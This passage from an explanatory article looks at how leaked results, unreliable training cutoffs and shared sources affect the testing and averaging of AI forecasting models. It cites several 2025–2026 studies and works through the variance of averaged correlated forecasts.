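Not every study finds such a clear effect. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without web search. The four Claude models scored between 0.196 and 0.220 (lower is better) on questions settled by the end of 2024, and between 0.183 and 0.192 on those settled from 30 June 2025. They did slightly better on the later questions, though one would expect the reverse if they were remembering results.

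The earlier questions were harder in one respect, because their answers were more evenly split between yes and no. In the paper's breakdown for Claude Opus, a forecaster who used the overall share of "yes" answers as the probability for every question would have scored 0.233 on the earlier questions and 0.215 on the later ones (lower is better). Opus beat this forecaster by 0.026 on the earlier questions and 0.022 on the later ones, so its advantage barely changed.

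Memory may still have helped with prominent events. In the earlier group, all four Claude models did at least as well on the most heavily traded questions as on the least traded ones, but in the later group they did worse on the most heavily traded ones. About 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's questions in the later, "post-cutoff" group had settled before its listed cutoff of January 2026, which could hide some of the effect of memory.

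*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) found a larger effect with 15 models and questions from Manifold, a play-money market. Models were 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate on questions settled before their own cutoffs. On the original 208 questions, the average forecast of five small models had a Brier score 35.8% higher (worse) than that of ten larger commercial models. On 94 questions settled after every cutoff, it was 8.9% higher. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth, though with so few questions some of the changes in rank could be due to chance.

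These studies measured the combined effect of everything the models had read. An updated prediction story about a World Cup match would add little to the leak, because thousands of match reports also give the score.

### Safer ways to test

The simplest remedy is to ask about events that haven't happened yet, so that no results can leak. ForecastBench and the World Cup study both did this. But a model can still copy other people's forecasts, as some did with the market prices on ForecastBench. A test could check whether a new model beats the published chatbot forecasts it can look up, just as Dominus checked whether entries beat those market prices.

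For backtests, researchers can replace live search with a frozen archive of pages saved at the time. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used Common Crawl's news archive and allowed only articles from at least a month before each question's settlement date. The articles still improved accuracy by 9% to 18%. But the archive has gaps because Reuters, the Associated Press and other publishers block the crawler. *Infini-News* (2026) reports that the number of archived articles dropped noticeably from about mid-2023, when many publishers added such blocks.

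Researchers also have to decide which date to trust. Lu and Zhang, whose experiment with false news articles used the same archive, found stated publication dates from 1995 to 2029 among pages crawled in 2024 and 2025. They therefore used the date the crawler saved each page. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) describes an archive of 18.8 million articles dated by their stated publication or modification date, or by crawl date when neither is given. The choice matters for the cup final story if the researcher wants only pages that were available on the Saturday.

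| Saved copy of the story | Using the publication date | Using the crawl date |
|---|---|---|
| Saved on Friday, prediction only | Included, fair | Included, fair |
| Saved on Monday, result added | Included, gives the answer | Left out |
| Saved on Monday, never updated | Included, fair | Left out, though fair |

In *CCFinance* (2026), a study of archived financial news, 237,193 of about 11.3 million usable copies, or about 2%, dated from two to seven days after publication. In that time, a match preview can be updated with the result. Using the crawl date instead of the publication date prevents this leak but also excludes some articles that don't reveal the result.

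A frozen archive doesn't remove what the model learned in training, so the events must also come after its training data ends. Stated cutoffs can be unreliable. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for a version of GPT-4o, but when Paleka and colleagues told the model that its cutoff was November, it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. This might have been a guess, since newspapers had discussed the meeting in October. It's safer to use events from after the model's release, as long as the developer doesn't later change the model or add news to its hidden instructions.

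### Why shared sources make averaging less useful

Averaging forecasts helps less when the forecasters make the same mistakes, as with the four World Cup chatbots. Models could pick up the same mistakes by reading the same published forecasts.

Suppose n forecasts have errors with the same variance v (the square of the standard deviation), and the errors of any two have correlation r. The variance of their sum has n terms of size v and n(n − 1) terms of size rv. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

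[nv + n(n − 1)rv] / n² = v(r + (1 − r)/n)

Adding forecasts shrinks (1 − r)/n but does not change r. The table shows the variance of the average as a percentage of the variance of one forecast.

| Forecasts averaged | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 47% | 85% |
| 10 | 10% | 28% | 79% |
| No limit | 0% | 20% | 77% |

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 Metaculus questions and found a correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro puts the usual correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. But 0.77 overstates how much the models share mistakes, because each model's error on a question is its forecast minus the same outcome. If three models independently gave chances close to 50% for a series of fair coin tosses, their errors would be almost perfectly correlated even though none had made a mistake.

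Correlations are also high when the answer is a fixed quantity instead of a chance event. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports correlations of about 0.64 to 0.67 between small models' errors in rough numerical estimates, after limiting the influence of extreme cases. This could be due to similar training text or to features of the questions.

Correlated errors can cause a large loss of accuracy. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined a combined forecast of American Covid-19 cases. The forecast was 34% better than a simple baseline, but could have been 97% better if the individual forecasts had been unbiased and their errors unrelated.

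Douven's study supports the same point for language models. On the 94 questions settled after every model's cutoff, the plain average of the 15 models' forecasts scored 0.313, worse than answering 50% every time. A weighted average, with weights learned from older questions, scored 0.241. It tended to give the most weight to models whose errors differed from the others', rather than to the most accurate models.

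Douven didn't trace the shared errors to published forecasts, though, and the models answered without web search. In the Polymarket study, the correlation between models' squared errors rose from 0.42 on the earlier questions to 0.62 on the later ones, which were less likely to be covered in the models' training data. Li, Li and Cong think the models were making similarly cautious guesses.

Reading the same forecast can even help a small group. Suppose each chatbot gives 30% weight to one published forecast and 70% to its own estimate, and that all the forecasts are unbiased, independent and equally accurate, with variance v. The variance of the average is then

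v(0.3² + 0.7²/n)

For four chatbots this is 0.21v, compared with 0.25v if none of them had read the story, because the published forecast acts as a fifth opinion. For ten chatbots it is 0.14v, compared with 0.10v. In this example, the story improves the average of up to five chatbots and worsens the average of six or more.

Prediction stories are often slanted, however, and averaging can't remove a slant that every chatbot shares.

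### Have prediction stories distorted a benchmark?

Nobody appears to have shown that chatbot prediction stories distorted any forecasting benchmark. El Lahib's team counted leaks from all kinds of pages and didn't report a separate figure for these stories. Paleka and colleagues also say they have no proof that the flaws they found inflated the published results of AI forecasters.

Chatbots could also distort a benchmark by influencing the human forecasters that models are compared against. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release, and found no clear sign that the human forecasts had moved towards the models' errors. But the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

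The World Cup study is an easy place to start, because the researchers asked the chatbots for their main web sources and kept every answer, so someone could count how many of those sources were prediction stories. A stronger test would be to run the same model twice on a frozen archive, once with the stories and once without. If the change in Brier score had a standard deviation of 0.1 across questions, then 400 questions would give a standard error of 0.1/√400, or 0.005, small enough to detect an average change of about 0.01. The questions should be about the tokens and matches that the stories cover, because removing the stories can't change a forecast on a subject they never mention.
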